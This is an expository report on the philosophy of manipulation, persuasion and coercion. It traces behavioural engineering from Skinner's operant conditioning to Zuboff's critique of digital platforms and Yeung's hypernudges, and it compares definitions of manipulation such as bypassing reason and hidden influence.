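# Behavioural Engineering, Persuasion and Manipulation

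## What persuasion, manipulation and coercion mean

Manipulation is influence that works neither by giving people good reasons nor by forcing them, and calling an act manipulative is usually a criticism. Philosophers seldom studied it in its own right until recently, when worry about online platforms and other technology led many of them to do so. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) starts with an everyday case. Tonya plans to do Y, but Irving wants her to do X. He has tried giving her reasons, without success, and is unwilling to use force or coercion. So he makes her feel guilty for preferring Y, exaggerates the advantages of X, or nags her until she gives in.

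Noggle lists ten such tactics, several with familiar names. Irving uses peer pressure if he convinces Tonya that her friends will scorn her for doing Y, gaslighting if he makes her doubt her own judgment so that she will rely on his, and emotional blackmail if he threatens to sulk or end the friendship. Noggle does not insist that all ten are always manipulative. If Y is seriously immoral, guilt may be what Tonya ought to feel, and then perhaps Irving is not manipulating her by making her feel it.

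Irving first tried rational persuasion, which means influencing someone by offering considerations that the influencer takes to be good reasons and that the person can assess. When Irving exaggerates the advantages of X, Tonya can still weigh the considerations he offers, but this is not rational persuasion because he does not believe them himself.

Researchers outside philosophy often use "persuasion" more loosely. Jongepier and Klenk (2022) point out in *Online manipulation* that communication scholars, for example, use the word for tactics that philosophers associate with manipulation. An experiment showing that a chatbot "persuades" people may therefore leave open whether the chatbot gave them good reasons or influenced them in some other way.

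### Where coercion begins

Coercion is getting someone to act by force or by threats that leave no acceptable alternative. Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion* distinguishes physical from volitional coercion. Physical coercion determines what a person's body does, as when someone pushes another to the floor or locks them up. Volitional coercion works through the victim's own choice. A robber who demands "your money or your life" makes handing over the money the only way to stay alive, so the victim chooses to hand it over.

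Most theorists think that threats coerce and ordinary offers do not. A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off unless they comply, so identifying one requires a baseline for "worse off". Robert Nozick, whose 1969 article still shapes the debate, distinguished two baselines, what normally happens and what morality requires, and used one example to show that they can give different answers. A slave owner beats his slave every morning. One day he proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does A. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, since the slave will be better off, but a threat compared with what morality requires, since nobody should be beating him at all. Nozick used whichever baseline the recipient prefers, which makes the proposal a threat. Critics objected to letting the victim's preference decide, and some denied that only threats coerce. David Zimmerman's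 example of a coercive offer is an employer who offers someone a badly paid job while preventing them from looking for work elsewhere. The example is directly relevant to anyone who controls both an offer and the alternatives to it, as a large platform sometimes does.

Theorists also disagree about whether coercion is wrong by definition. On what Kiener calls moralised views, only illegitimate proposals coerce, so "sleep with me or I will fire you" is coercion and "do your job or I will fire you" is not. Opponents of these views reply that a police officer who shouts "drop the gun or I will shoot" coerces the gunman as a robber coerces his victim, but with justification. The working definition above follows the opponents' view, so it covers the officer too.

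Irving's threat to end the friendship shows how blurred the border between manipulation and coercion is. Tonya can usually do Y and put up with the sulking, so she has an acceptable alternative and he has not coerced her. If she depended on Irving for her housing, the same threat might well leave her no acceptable alternative. Allen Wood puts manipulation and coercion on a single scale for this sort of reason, and Marcia Baron thinks manipulation can become so strong that it is indistinguishable from coercion.

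Manipulation lies somewhere between rational persuasion and coercion, but so do other kinds of influence. Wearing a good suit to a job interview, for example, is hardly rational persuasion, since one day's clothes give little reason to think well of a candidate, but few people would call it manipulation. Jongepier and Klenk add that "influence that is not coercive" is a poor definition because it relies on concepts of coercion and persuasion that philosophers do not understand very well either. Here, manipulation means influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion and that people usually consider faulty. Philosophers disagree about what the fault is. The main proposals are that manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning, tricks them, or pressures them.

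### Identifying manipulation and judging it

Noggle separates two questions that a theory of manipulation has to answer. The identification question is which forms of influence are manipulative. The evaluation question is when manipulation is wrong, and why. In *An Elusive Concept*, Cohen (2025) likewise separates what "manipulation" means from its moral status.

A definition of manipulation limits the plausible views about when it is wrong, and vice versa. Suppose someone defines manipulation as every influence other than rational persuasion and coercion, and adds that manipulation is always wrong, whatever the consequences. Then wearing a suit to make a good impression at an interview is wrong, as is every other non-coercive influence that doesn't consist of giving reasons. Hardly anyone will accept that, so one must reject either the definition or the claim that manipulation is always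 wrong.

Few philosophers define manipulation as wrongful influence, in the way that murder is defined as wrongful killing. Wood objects that moral argument should point to facts about a situation that give us reason to condemn it, and a word that already includes the condemnation cannot do that. Jongepier and Klenk give the example of someone who asks what is morally wrong with social media and is told that it can be manipulative. That person seems to have learned something, but would have learned very little if "manipulative" just meant "wrongfully influential".

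The evaluation question also covers how wrong manipulation is. Many philosophers regard it as at most a pro tanto wrong, meaning that it is wrong to some extent but other considerations may outweigh this. If Irving nags a frightened Tonya into keeping a hospital appointment, he may be justified, but persuading her would still have been better.

### Two versions of autonomy

The most common complaint against manipulation is that it interferes with autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* defines being autonomous as governing oneself by considerations and desires that are "not simply imposed externally upon one" but belong to one's authentic self. Everybody's actions have outside causes, so it is difficult to say which causes take self-government away. In the encyclopedia's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), Sarah Buss and Andrea Westlund report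 wide agreement that brainwashing and addiction do so, but no agreement about how.

On one account of autonomy, a person governs herself when she endorses the motive she acts on, meaning that it fits her own point of view on what she is doing. Harry Frankfurt located that point of view in her desires about which of her desires should move her, Gary Watson in her judgments about what is worth doing, and Michael Bratman in her longer-term plans. An addict who gives in to a craving he hates is not autonomous on this account, but an addict who has no objection to his addiction is, even if he could not resist the drug if he tried. On a strict view of this kind, it does not matter how he came to be content with his addiction or how well informed he is.

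On the other version, a person governs herself only if her motives, or the processes that produce them, respond to a sufficiently wide range of reasons for and against what she does. By this standard, the contented addict does not govern himself if nothing he could learn about the drug would ever change his motives. A related but weaker view requires only that people be able to examine their motives in light of what else they believe and want, and change them accordingly, even if they get their reasons wrong. Buss and Westlund's example is someone whose education took away her ability to question her own attitudes, so that her "programmers" govern her even if she sincerely agrees with them.

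The two versions give different results for Irving's tactics. If Tonya gives in to his nagging for the sake of peace and quiet, and despises herself for it, she rejects the motive she acted on, so by the endorsement test she did not govern herself. Yet she responded to a good reason, which was that she wanted the nagging to stop. If she instead does X out of guilt that Irving has stirred up over nothing, and is rather proud of being someone whom guilt can move, she endorses her motive but is not responding to any real reason.

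The difference matters more when the influence lasts a long time. If an app shapes someone's tastes over several years and they end up liking those tastes, they have no complaint about lost autonomy under a strict endorsement view. They might have one under a view based on reasons, depending on how the app affected their ability to reconsider their tastes. Anyone worried about long-run influence therefore has grounds to prefer some form of the reasons-based view, or at least to add a condition to the endorsement view about where people's attitudes came from.

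### Everyday manipulation and wholesale reprogramming

In debates about free will, "manipulation" usually means something far more drastic than anything Irving does. Noggle calls it global manipulation, in which someone reprograms all or most of a person's mental states by supernatural means, by engineering the brain directly, or by radical indoctrination. Philosophers mostly use such cases in an argument about determinism, the view that earlier causes fix everything that happens. The argument is that the victim of global manipulation seems to have no free will, and that a person in a deterministic universe is in a similar position because causes outside her control produced all her motives too. The conclusion is that if determinism is true, nobody has free will.

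Tonya, by contrast, still makes up her own mind, and most philosophers of manipulation would say that she acts voluntarily. People can easily confuse her case with the drastic one, which makes ordinary influence look far more powerful than anyone has shown it to be. Noggle thinks that popular accounts, and some philosophical ones, almost certainly wildly exaggerate how well subliminal advertising, hypnosis and conditioning work. Jongepier and Klenk note that some of the boldest claims about personalised influence come from the companies that sell it.

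It is an open question whether everyday manipulation takes away a little of what global manipulation takes away entirely, and Noggle names only two philosophers who have explored the connection. The question would matter for a campaign that made thousands of small changes to one person's surroundings over ten years. Such a campaign would be hard to classify, because each change might be milder than a guilt trip while their combined effect might be closer to indoctrination.

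### Orchestration and behavioural engineering

Most of Irving's tactics work on Tonya's mind, but he could change her circumstances instead. He could let her reservation for Y lapse, get her friends to sign up for X first, or make X the default. Orchestration here means getting people to act as wanted by arranging their options, timing, surroundings or the people around them, rather than by offering them considerations.

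This definition of orchestration is a working one, since the word has no settled meaning in the field. The nearest established idea is situational manipulation, which Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, distinguishes from psychological manipulation. His examples include redrawing electoral districts to favour one party and adding an amendment that makes a bill's own supporters vote against it. Orchestration is meant to be broader and morally neutral. A teacher who seats two talkative pupils at opposite ends of the room orchestrates their behaviour, but few people would think she had done anything wrong.

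It is an open question whether orchestration can count as manipulation. Joseph Raz, whom Noggle quotes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thought that coercion changes a person's options, while manipulation leaves them alone and "perverts the way that person reaches decisions" or forms preferences and goals. If he is right, Irving does not manipulate Tonya when he lets her reservation lapse, though she may feel she has as much to complain about as if he had.

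This report uses "behavioural engineering" to mean the organised practice of measuring what people do, intervening, and adjusting the intervention based on the results until they behave in a chosen way. The psychologist B. F. Skinner proposed something like it for whole societies, and Shoshana Zuboff has accused digital platforms of practising it.

*Manipulation*, by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, opens with a 2012 experiment in which Facebook's data scientists altered the feeds of 689,003 users for one week. Some users saw fewer posts with positive words and some saw fewer with negative words, and the scientists looked at whether the emotions those users displayed online changed as well. Facebook intervened and measured on a very large scale, but it did not repeatedly adjust the feeds towards a chosen result. Noggle, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes an algorithm that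 does all three. It tries out different content, notifications and page designs, and keeps whatever raises some target behaviour, such as buying certain products or voting for a certain candidate. The algorithm can find an effective tactic without anyone choosing it or even knowing what it is.

Economists use a related term, "behavioral manipulation", in a narrower sense. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* summarises a model in which a platform offers a user one of several products, and the user learns only slowly how good a product is. Some products are "glossy", meaning they look better than they are, and AI tools let the platform identify them. In the model, AI benefits users if the gloss wears off quickly. If the gloss lasts, manipulation leaves users worse off, and a larger range of products lets the platform manipulate them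 more.

The fault in that model is that users mistake bad products for good ones. Behavioural engineering, as defined here, need not involve such a mistake. A health service could test six truthful letters about vaccination and keep sending the one that brings in the most people. It would be measuring, intervening and adjusting, but each letter might still be rational persuasion. One could object that the service now chooses its reasons for how well they work rather than how good they are, though it is not clear how much that should count against it.

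### A separate category, or better tools

Behavioural engineering may be a moral category of its own, or it may be manipulation done with better tools. Jongepier and Klenk similarly ask whether online manipulation is the regular kind gone online or a new phenomenon. Much of their discussion fits the view that it is regular manipulation with better tools, since they describe personalisation and opacity, among other features of digital technology, as "aggravating factors", and a factor can only aggravate something that already exists. These factors make manipulation more effective or worse, or harder for people to avoid or contest. The same book's *Introduction and overview of chapters* describes a stronger worry behind the public reaction against technology companies, that the influence of algorithmic systems can be "distinctly manipulative" and especially problematic for that reason.

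To defend behavioural engineering as a separate category from persuasion, manipulation and coercion, one would have to show that steering many people, while measuring and adjusting the effect, is wrong in some way even when it tricks nobody, pressures nobody and removes no options. Those who think it only adds better tools to the existing categories have to explain why scale and precision seem to matter so much.

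Conceptual argument can test a definition against cases and show what it commits us to, while surveys can check whether people outside philosophy sort those cases the same way. Controlled experiments can show whether a technique changes what people do, and field evidence can show whether it still does so in ordinary use. For legal purposes, officials must also be able to apply the definition, and Sunstein thinks an approximate one is enough for that, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

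Some of the disputed claims are empirical. Klenk and Hancock (2019) argue in *Autonomy and online manipulation* that nobody can show that manipulative online technology reduces people's autonomy without testing whether it does. Experiments that measure only changes in opinion may be a poor guide to what people will do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports no evidence of a correlation between AI's effects on people's attitudes and its effects on their behaviour.

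## Proposals to engineer behaviour, from Skinner to digital platforms

People claimed to have a technology for controlling behaviour long before digital platforms existed. The best-known claim came from B. F. Skinner (1904–90), an American psychologist who thought that what he learned from experiments on laboratory animals could help to redesign society. His proposals show what engineering behaviour originally meant, and several objections to them also apply to later claims about technology companies.

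### Skinner's technology of behaviour

Skinner's main tool was operant conditioning, which changes how often someone does something by changing what happens afterwards. In *Beyond Freedom and Dignity*, Skinner (1971) calls a consequence a reinforcer if it makes the behaviour before it more likely to recur. Food is a reinforcer for a hungry animal. Relief can be one too. Someone who escapes a hot sun by moving into the shade is more likely to do so again. The pattern of rewards also matters. A lottery pays out after an unpredictable and usually large number of tickets, and Skinner thought governments could exploit this pattern to raise money without the resistance that taxes provoke.

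Skinner had already imagined a whole community run on such principles in his novel *Walden Two* (1948). SF Encyclopedia's *Skinner, B F* describes its inhabitants as "successful experiments in behavioural engineering", and Time's 1971 profile *Skinner's Utopia* calls the community's fictional founder, Frazier, an alter ego of Skinner. In one of Frazier's exercises, meant to teach self-control, each small child gets a lollipop and may eat it later in the day if they haven't licked it before then. The lollipop is coated in powdered sugar so that the staff can see whether it has been licked. *B. F. Skinner and technology's nation* places the novel in a larger American tradition of social engineering and links it to the Technocracy Movement of the 1930s.

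*Beyond Freedom and Dignity* argues for the programme in non-fiction. Skinner starts from the claim that people's genes and surroundings always control what they do. When a teacher leaves pupils alone, their homes, friends and past experiences still control them. People object to control mainly when it hurts, as whipping and threats do, because pain makes them want to escape or fight back. They object much less to control through wages, praise and affection. Skinner concludes that people need to be rid only of the kinds of control that harm them. He would do this by redesigning the social environment, which in his view leaves only the question of who designs it and how.

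Skinner also worried about pleasant control, though his argument can sound like a case for tyranny. He pointed out that rewards can have harmful consequences later, and he thought the real threat was a system of slavery so well designed that no slave revolts. He quoted Rousseau's advice that a teacher should let a child believe he is in control while arranging his surroundings so that he wants to do only what the teacher wants. Rousseau trusted teachers to use this power well, but Skinner replied that benevolence does not guarantee against misuse. He relied more on "countercontrol", in which people escape from or attack those who control them. By his own account, though, pleasant control provokes little countercontrol, so it is hard to see what would protect people who are happy under it.

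Skinner also denied that giving reasons is fundamentally different from other ways of influencing people. An adult who sees a child using a knife dangerously can take it away, shame the child, or explain what happens when people cut towards themselves. For Skinner, these are all ways of dealing with the same behaviour, and the explanation works only because the child has already been extensively conditioned in how to respond to words. He thought defenders of freedom approve of changing people's minds because it is an ineffective way of changing what they do. If he is right, persuasion and manipulation differ only in how strong and how visible they are.

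That conclusion does not follow. A true explanation and a frightening lie about the knife might make the child equally careful, and both would depend on the same earlier conditioning. But the child can test the explanation on other knives and find that it is true of them too. Skinner could describe this as a difference in later consequences, but it would still be the difference between giving someone a reason and tricking them.

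### Rogers, Chomsky and Dworkin on control

The psychotherapist Carl Rogers debated Skinner at the American Psychological Association's annual meeting in September 1956, and *Science* published the exchange that November as *Some Issues Concerning the Control of Human Behavior*. Dooley notes in *Kuhn and Psychology* that neither man felt any need to argue that psychology could be used for control; they disagreed about whether it should be.

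Rogers was, if anything, too easily impressed by what psychologists could do. *Implications of Recent Advances in Prediction and Control of Behavior*, his paper from the mid-1950s, listed their achievements, from influencing what people buy to getting them to report judgments that contradict their own senses. In one experiment he cited, by Richard Crutchfield, majority opinion strongly influenced about a third of responses even when it was clearly false. Rogers thought educators would soon be able to produce "passive followers or independent citizens", and would have to choose which.

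Rogers's first argument against Skinner was that somebody has to choose the purpose of a scientific project before it begins. A science of behaviour can show which rewards make children obedient, but not that children ought to be obedient. Skinner hoped that an experimental analysis of behaviour would resolve ethical questions too. Rogers seems right on this point, and his argument doesn't depend on free will. Even if surroundings control everything people do, a designer still needs a goal and cannot get one by measuring what works.

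Rogers's second argument came from therapy. He said that clients whose therapists control them become submissive and rigid, while clients whose therapists refuse to do so become more open and creative, and he took this as evidence that freedom and choice are real. Skinner answered that when a therapist gives up control, it passes to other forces in the client's world. He later wrote in *About Behaviorism* that one cannot help a person without arranging an environment that exerts control. Skinner has the stronger argument here. Rogers himself described therapy as providing certain conditions, such as a genuine and accepting therapist, after which certain changes in the client predictably follow. That sounds a lot like arranging an environment, though it differs in its aim of helping the client direct himself.

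The linguist Noam Chomsky attacked the assumption that Rogers had shared with Skinner. In *The Case Against B.F. Skinner*, Chomsky (1971) quotes Skinner's claim that "the outlines of a technology are already clear" and objects that Skinner presents no evidence for it. Chomsky argues that Skinner's claims are false if read literally and only restate common knowledge if read loosely. Nobody doubts, for example, that the temperature affects how likely Chomsky is to go to the beach, but he found virtually no predictions more specific than that. He thought psychologists should have to produce evidence for their claims, just as a physicist would after announcing that windmills would meet all future energy needs.

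Chomsky attacked Skinner's speculations about society, which he distinguished from the laboratory work on conditioning. A text from the early 1970s in the *Library of the History of Autism Research, Behaviorism & Psychiatry* reports "mixed results" from using behavioural science to manage people, including spectacular successes and outright failures. Such results fall far short of a technology for designing a culture, but a company does not need a general science of behaviour to find out by trial and error which button gets more clicks. Chomsky's objection is therefore much stronger against Skinner's grand programme than against narrow claims that have been tested.

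In his 1976 paper *Autonomy and Behavior Control*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin asked whether methods such as operant conditioning, psychotropic drugs and brain surgery affect autonomy in different ways. The question is interesting only if autonomy is possible and worth having. According to *Exotic Journeys*, a philosophy teaching text, Dworkin's account of autonomy has two parts. The first is authenticity, meaning that a person identifies with what motivates him. A man who wants to learn to ski might discover that his motive is envy of his brother, who has always excelled at sports. He can then wish that envy did not move him, or he can reaffirm the desire, in which case it is authentically his. The second part is procedural independence, meaning that the person did not come to identify with his motives through other people's manipulation or deception.

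Procedural independence concerns where people's attitudes came from, and a strict endorsement view of autonomy has no such condition. It also lets Dworkin judge an influence by more than its technique. A smoker who takes up a programme that makes tobacco taste nauseating can remain autonomous, although this is a crude form of conditioning. A smoker who has not been conditioned may still not be autonomous if he is content to smoke because the government and the cigarette industry deliberately withheld evidence of the harm.

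Skinner would say that surroundings also determine which motives people identify with. Dworkin can accept this, because his account only requires that some causes of identification be worse than others. A more awkward problem is that Dworkin uses manipulation to explain independence. Anyone who accepts his account and then defines manipulation as whatever undermines autonomy is giving a circular definition.

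### Zuboff's three methods

Shoshana Zuboff, a professor emerita at Harvard Business School, thinks that technology companies have built something like the machinery Skinner wanted, for commercial purposes. *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action* (Zuboff, 2019) starts with Google, which at first used search records to improve its search engine. Around 2001, under pressure from investors, the company began using them to match advertisements to users, and so to sell predictions of what people would do. Better predictions are worth more, and companies gradually learned that the surest way to predict behaviour is to shape it. Zuboff names three ways to do this: tuning, herding and conditioning.

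Tuning means using subtle cues at well-chosen times and places to influence what people do. One technique Zuboff lists is making a BUY button appear on someone's phone as their endorphins rise at the end of a run.

Herding means controlling key parts of a person's immediate situation so that fewer alternatives remain. An example would be shutting down a car's engine when an insurance payment is late. Zuboff's own example is the phone game Pokémon Go, which led players to restaurants, bars and shops that had paid for the visits. A software engineer told her that his industry can "engineer the context around a particular behavior and force change that way". *The Language of Shoshana Zuboff*, a glossary of her terms, says that herding "enables remote orchestration of human situations", which is the source of the term "orchestration". The working definition of orchestration is broader than herding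 because the arranging need not happen remotely or remove any alternatives.

Conditioning applies Skinner's method, using software to deliver the rewards. Another engineer described recording people's behaviour, sorting it into good and bad, and developing "treatments" or "data pellets" that select the good behaviour. "Data pellets" presumably alludes to the food pellets that laboratory animals earn by pressing a lever.

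These methods work on people in very different ways. A driver who needs the car may have no acceptable alternative to paying, so shutting down the engine is close to coercion. A Pokémon Go player can walk past the bar, but may not know that the bar paid to bring her there. Zuboff says that companies carry out behavioural modification "always outside the awareness of its human targets", which describes the player much better than the driver, who will almost certainly notice that the car has stopped.

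According to Zuboff, companies apply all these methods automatically, using data, to produce results for paying customers. She contrasts this with totalitarian rule, which tried to possess people "from the inside out". A company that wants someone to enter a restaurant does not need to change what that person believes or values. Zuboff calls this attitude "radical indifference" to people's meanings and motives, and traces it to Skinner's kind of behaviourism, which reduces experience to behaviour that an observer can measure. However, Skinner had a social ideal in mind, while the companies she describes will shape behaviour in whatever way their customers pay for.

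### Hypernudges and techno-social engineering

In 2017, the legal scholar Karen Yeung introduced the term "hypernudge" to describe the mechanism more exactly. A nudge changes how options are presented without forbidding any of them or changing their costs much. A canteen that puts fruit at eye level nudges all its customers in the same way until someone moves the fruit. A hypernudge differs from person to person and keeps changing in response to what each person does.

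Recommendation systems are a familiar case. Culture Digitally's *Are Surveillance Capitalists Behaviorists?* explains how Twitter's worked, without using Yeung's term, and the process has the structure she describes:

1. The system records which tweets a user reads and how long she spends on them.
2. Engineers use these records to train a classifier, a program that scores how likely she is to read any given tweet.
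3. The system runs the tweets she might receive through the classifier and recommends only those with high scores.
4. Her response becomes new training data, which changes the scores and therefore what she sees next.

Yeung adds two wider loops. In the first, the operator also receives the data and can reuse it for other purposes. In the second, patterns across all users change what each of them sees. Two users with identical histories could see different things a month apart because other people's behaviour had changed in between.

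The loop can work without anyone understanding why a particular tweet holds a particular user's attention, but someone has to decide what the system should maximise, which is Rogers's point about the bridge. In the Twitter example, the engineers chose reading. If they had chosen what users say a week later that they were glad to have read, the same loop would have produced a different feed. The loop can also only keep the most effective of the available options, so it has little power over someone if none of them affects that person much.

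In *Re-Engineering Humanity*, Frischmann and Selinger (2018) use a much wider concept, techno-social engineering, which covers processes in which technologies and social forces "align and impact how we think, perceive, and act". They considered "influence", "shape" and "manipulate" before choosing "engineer", partly because engineers design and use tools to achieve chosen ends, and partly because the word prompts comparison between designing environments and designing the people who live in them. One of their examples is the online contract. Its design makes reading the terms pointless, so people see the button and click it, which Frischmann and Selinger compare to a stimulus and a response.

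A definition this broad covers clocks and traffic lights, so they add a two-step test. The first step is to determine whether people in some setting are behaving like simple machines, so that a machine could replace them without losing anything significant. If they are, the second step is to determine whether this is bad for them. Drivers stopping at a red light arguably meet the first condition, but few people would think this harms them. People who click "I agree" also meet it, and they may be giving up legal rights without thinking about it. The result depends mostly on the second step, which requires a view about which human capacities are worth protecting.

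Some of the book's examples are less convincing than others. Frischmann and Selinger say that advertisements for the same pair of shoes follow people around the internet to wear them down, because resisting temptation uses up willpower. This theory of willpower was popular in psychology, but when Martin Hagger and colleagues repeated a standard experiment on it across 23 laboratories in 2016, they found almost no effect.

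Techno-social engineering can also happen without anyone directing it. Frischmann and Selinger compare it to the tragedy of the commons, in which herders ruin a shared pasture even though each acts rationally in adding one more sheep. People adopt one convenient device after another, each for good reasons, and may end up with lives that nobody chose for them. Such undirected change falls outside behavioural engineering as defined here, which requires someone to be steering people towards a chosen behaviour.

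### Doubts about the label and the power

Critics have questioned both Zuboff's history and her estimate of what the companies can do. Culture Digitally argues that most platform engineers are not Skinner's heirs. By the 1960s, cognitive science, which treats the mind as a processor of information, had replaced behaviourism as the dominant approach in psychology. Behavioural economics grew out of cognitive science. Nir Eyal, who wrote a popular guide to building habit-forming products, says he drew on behavioural economics and wants designers to help people do what they already want to do. Engineers of music recommendation systems told the anthropologist Nick Seaver that they need to "hook" listeners, but many also saw themselves as guides or educators.

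The evidence on this is mixed, as the same post acknowledges. Eyal borrows the idea of variable rewards from Skinner, and Natasha Schüll found that designers of casino slot machines had no lofty view of their customers and simply wanted to hook them. It is also unclear how much the engineers' intellectual influences matter, since the loop in a recommendation system works the same way whichever psychologists its designers have read. Their stated purpose matters more, and one can partly check it against what they have told the system to maximise.

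The more damaging criticism is that people who warn about these companies repeat the companies' own advertising. Cambridge Analytica, a political data firm that used Facebook profiles, told campaigns that it could sway voters. Culture Digitally complains that the 2018 scandal became an argument over whether the firm had manipulated people into voting for Donald Trump, when it was better evidence of Facebook's carelessness with data. Chomsky made a similar complaint about Skinner, but now it is the critics who take the technology's power for granted.

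Zuboff is open to this objection. She writes that the new methods aim at behaviour that "reliably, definitively, and certainly" leads to commercial results, but much of her evidence about how well they work consists of remarks by people in the business. One of them, the chief data scientist of a drugstore chain, boasts that he can make people do things, "even if it's just five percent of people". Five per cent of a large chain's customers could be worth a lot of money, but the technique would still have failed on the other 95 per cent. Skinner was more modest, writing that surroundings seldom trigger behaviour in the all-or-nothing way that a reflex does, and usually just make it more likely.

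### What distinguishes engineering from a single act of influence

Whatever its actual power, engineering as these authors describe it has some features that one person's attempt to influence another usually lacks, most obviously measurement and feedback. Irving has a little of both, since he can see whether his nagging has worked on Tonya and try guilt if it hasn't. But he can learn only from her responses, while a platform can try many approaches on millions of people and use the results from some of them to influence the rest.

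Behavioural engineering can involve much or little control over people's surroundings. Frazier runs the whole community in which his children grow up, and a platform decides what appears on its own pages. Someone who sends out letters and counts the replies controls very little, but is still measuring and adjusting.

Indifference to reasons is the feature most easily misunderstood, because this kind of engineering can still use reasons. A system that maximises sales will show an accurate product review if the review sells more shoes than a misleading countdown clock, and will switch to the clock as soon as the clock sells more. The health service that tests six truthful letters about vaccination also measures and adjusts, but it is not indifferent to reasons, because it rules out untruthful letters before the test begins, however many people they might bring in.

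## Definitions of manipulation by how the influence works

A system that switches between an accurate review and a misleading countdown clock, depending on which sells more shoes, is engineering behaviour. Whether it also manipulates its customers depends on what manipulation is. Most philosophers who define manipulation do so by how the influence works on the person, whether by bypassing her reasoning, tricking her or pressuring her. A few focus instead on the influencer's attitude, but this is hard to apply to software, which may not have one. Each definition fits some cases very well but faces counterexamples that its defenders have struggled to answer.

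### Bypassing reason

One definition of manipulation is influence that bypasses reason, meaning that it produces behaviour without any input from the person's deliberation. The best example in its favour is an imaginary form of subliminal advertising, much more powerful than the real kind. If the words "Drink Coke", shown too briefly for anyone to notice, made people go out and buy Coke, those people would never have considered whether to buy it, and nearly everyone would call the advertiser manipulative.

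Eric Cave describes a more ordinary case, in which a man has grudgingly agreed to go to the theatre with a friend who has a compulsion to check the stove. Halfway there, the man sets off his friend's compulsion. They turn back and miss the play, as he intended. Cave calls this "motive manipulation" because it works on unconscious motives instead of conscious concerns.

If manipulation has to bypass reason completely, very little influence counts as manipulation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, none of Irving's tactics would count, since Tonya keeps deliberating throughout, however badly. In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (2014), the philosopher Moti Gorin describes a case, called Election, in which the manipulator depends on his victims' reasoning. Jones is running for president of the United States and needs the votes of religious conservatives. He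 is very sceptical about God and Scripture, but he regularly quotes Scripture when he argues for his platform. Some voters infer that he is like them and vote for him partly for that reason. Jones has plausibly manipulated them, yet he would have had no reason to quote Scripture if he had thought them incapable of making the inference.

Jones might still be said to have subverted the voters' reasoning, even though he did not bypass it. Gorin considers several meanings of "subvert". One is creating a state of mind that stops people from thinking properly, as when officials frighten the public before proposing a security bill that will enrich their patrons. But some manipulators exploit a flaw that is already there. In one example, Ms Jackson, who is ninety and very ill, wants a treatment her doctor considers futile. The doctor could tell her that 90 per cent of patients survive it. Instead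 he tells her that 10 per cent do not, which is equally true, and she decides it is too risky. He has exploited the framing effect, people's tendency to judge the same facts differently when the wording changes, without creating any state of mind that interferes with her thinking.

One could instead define manipulation as stopping reasoning from doing its job, which is to help people achieve their own aims. That covers Ms Jackson, who wants to live as long as possible. Gorin's counterexample is Jacques, who believes in God and has concluded after long reflection that life without God would not be worth living. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, gives him the most powerful arguments against God's existence that he can find. Jacques thinks them over, accepts them and kills himself. Given what he believed and valued, his reasoning worked as it should, but James seems to have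 manipulated him. A defender could reply that Jacques was wrong about what makes life worth living and that James exploited the error. That may well be true, but the fault would then lie in a mistaken belief, and the definition would become a version of the one that treats manipulation as trickery.

A looser definition, which counts every non-rational influence as bypassing reason, has the opposite problem of being too broad. Showing graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body to smokers who already know the risks would count as manipulation, and so would asking a bully to imagine being on the receiving end. Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp similarly define psychological manipulation as changing mental processes other than those involved in understanding. In *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, the philosopher Anne Barnhill objects that this is also too broad, because asking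 someone out on a date in a cute, flirtatious manner needn't be manipulative, even though it doesn't increase their understanding of anything.

It seems right to count well-founded fear and sympathy as rational responses, but that doesn't settle which appeals to emotion are faulty, as the definition was supposed to do. Massimo Renzo's recent version drops the idea of bypassing. He thinks manipulators use people's ability to respond to reasons, interfering with it so that people either fail to do what they have reason to do or do it for the wrong reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's worry about such views is that there are many sorts of reasons. Ms Jackson's own aims gave her a reason to insist on the treatment, while the needs of younger patients arguably gave her a moral reason to refuse it. Whether her doctor made her respond worse therefore depends on which reasons one has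 in mind, though Renzo could reply that she at least refused for the wrong reason.

### Hidden influence

The most influential version of the bypassing idea requires only that the person not notice the influence. The political theorist Alan Ware suggested an early form of it in 1981, when he described manipulation as covert in the sense that the target does not know or understand how someone is influencing her. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) wrote that "manipulation is hidden influence", meaning influence that people are not consciously aware of and could not easily become aware of. The second condition is important because people overlook many things that they would see at once if they checked.

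Ms Jackson's case fits this definition well. She knows what her doctor told her but not that the wording determined her choice, and thinking harder about the treatment is unlikely to reveal this. Gaslighting and misdirection fit too. If autonomy requires people to reflect critically on what moves them, the definition also explains why manipulation seems to threaten autonomy, since people can hardly reflect on an influence they do not notice.

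A good deal of manipulation happens in the open. In one of Barnhill's cases, Janice has booked a holiday in Brazil, but her father Mike thinks she should save the money. He spends a weekend telling her that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she goes to such a dangerous country. Janice feels very guilty and cancels. Barnhill thinks Janice might be "lucidly aware" of what her father is doing and how, as people often are. Nagging is an even clearer counterexample to the claim that manipulation is always hidden, since it could hardly work on someone who didn't notice it.

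Some philosophers reply that manipulators must hide their intentions, rather than the influence itself. Radim Belohrad holds that a manipulator always projects intentions that differ from his real ones. This covers Mike, who talks about danger when his real objection is the cost, and Jones, who hides his reason for quoting Scripture, but not a teenager who nags for a new phone, since everyone in the house knows what the teenager wants. Gregory Whitfield requires only that manipulators be able to deny their intentions plausibly, but the teenager can't do that either.

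Barnhill has a simpler explanation of why manipulation is often secret. Manipulators prefer to hide what they are doing because hiding it makes it more likely to work. On this account, influence can be manipulative even when it is done openly.

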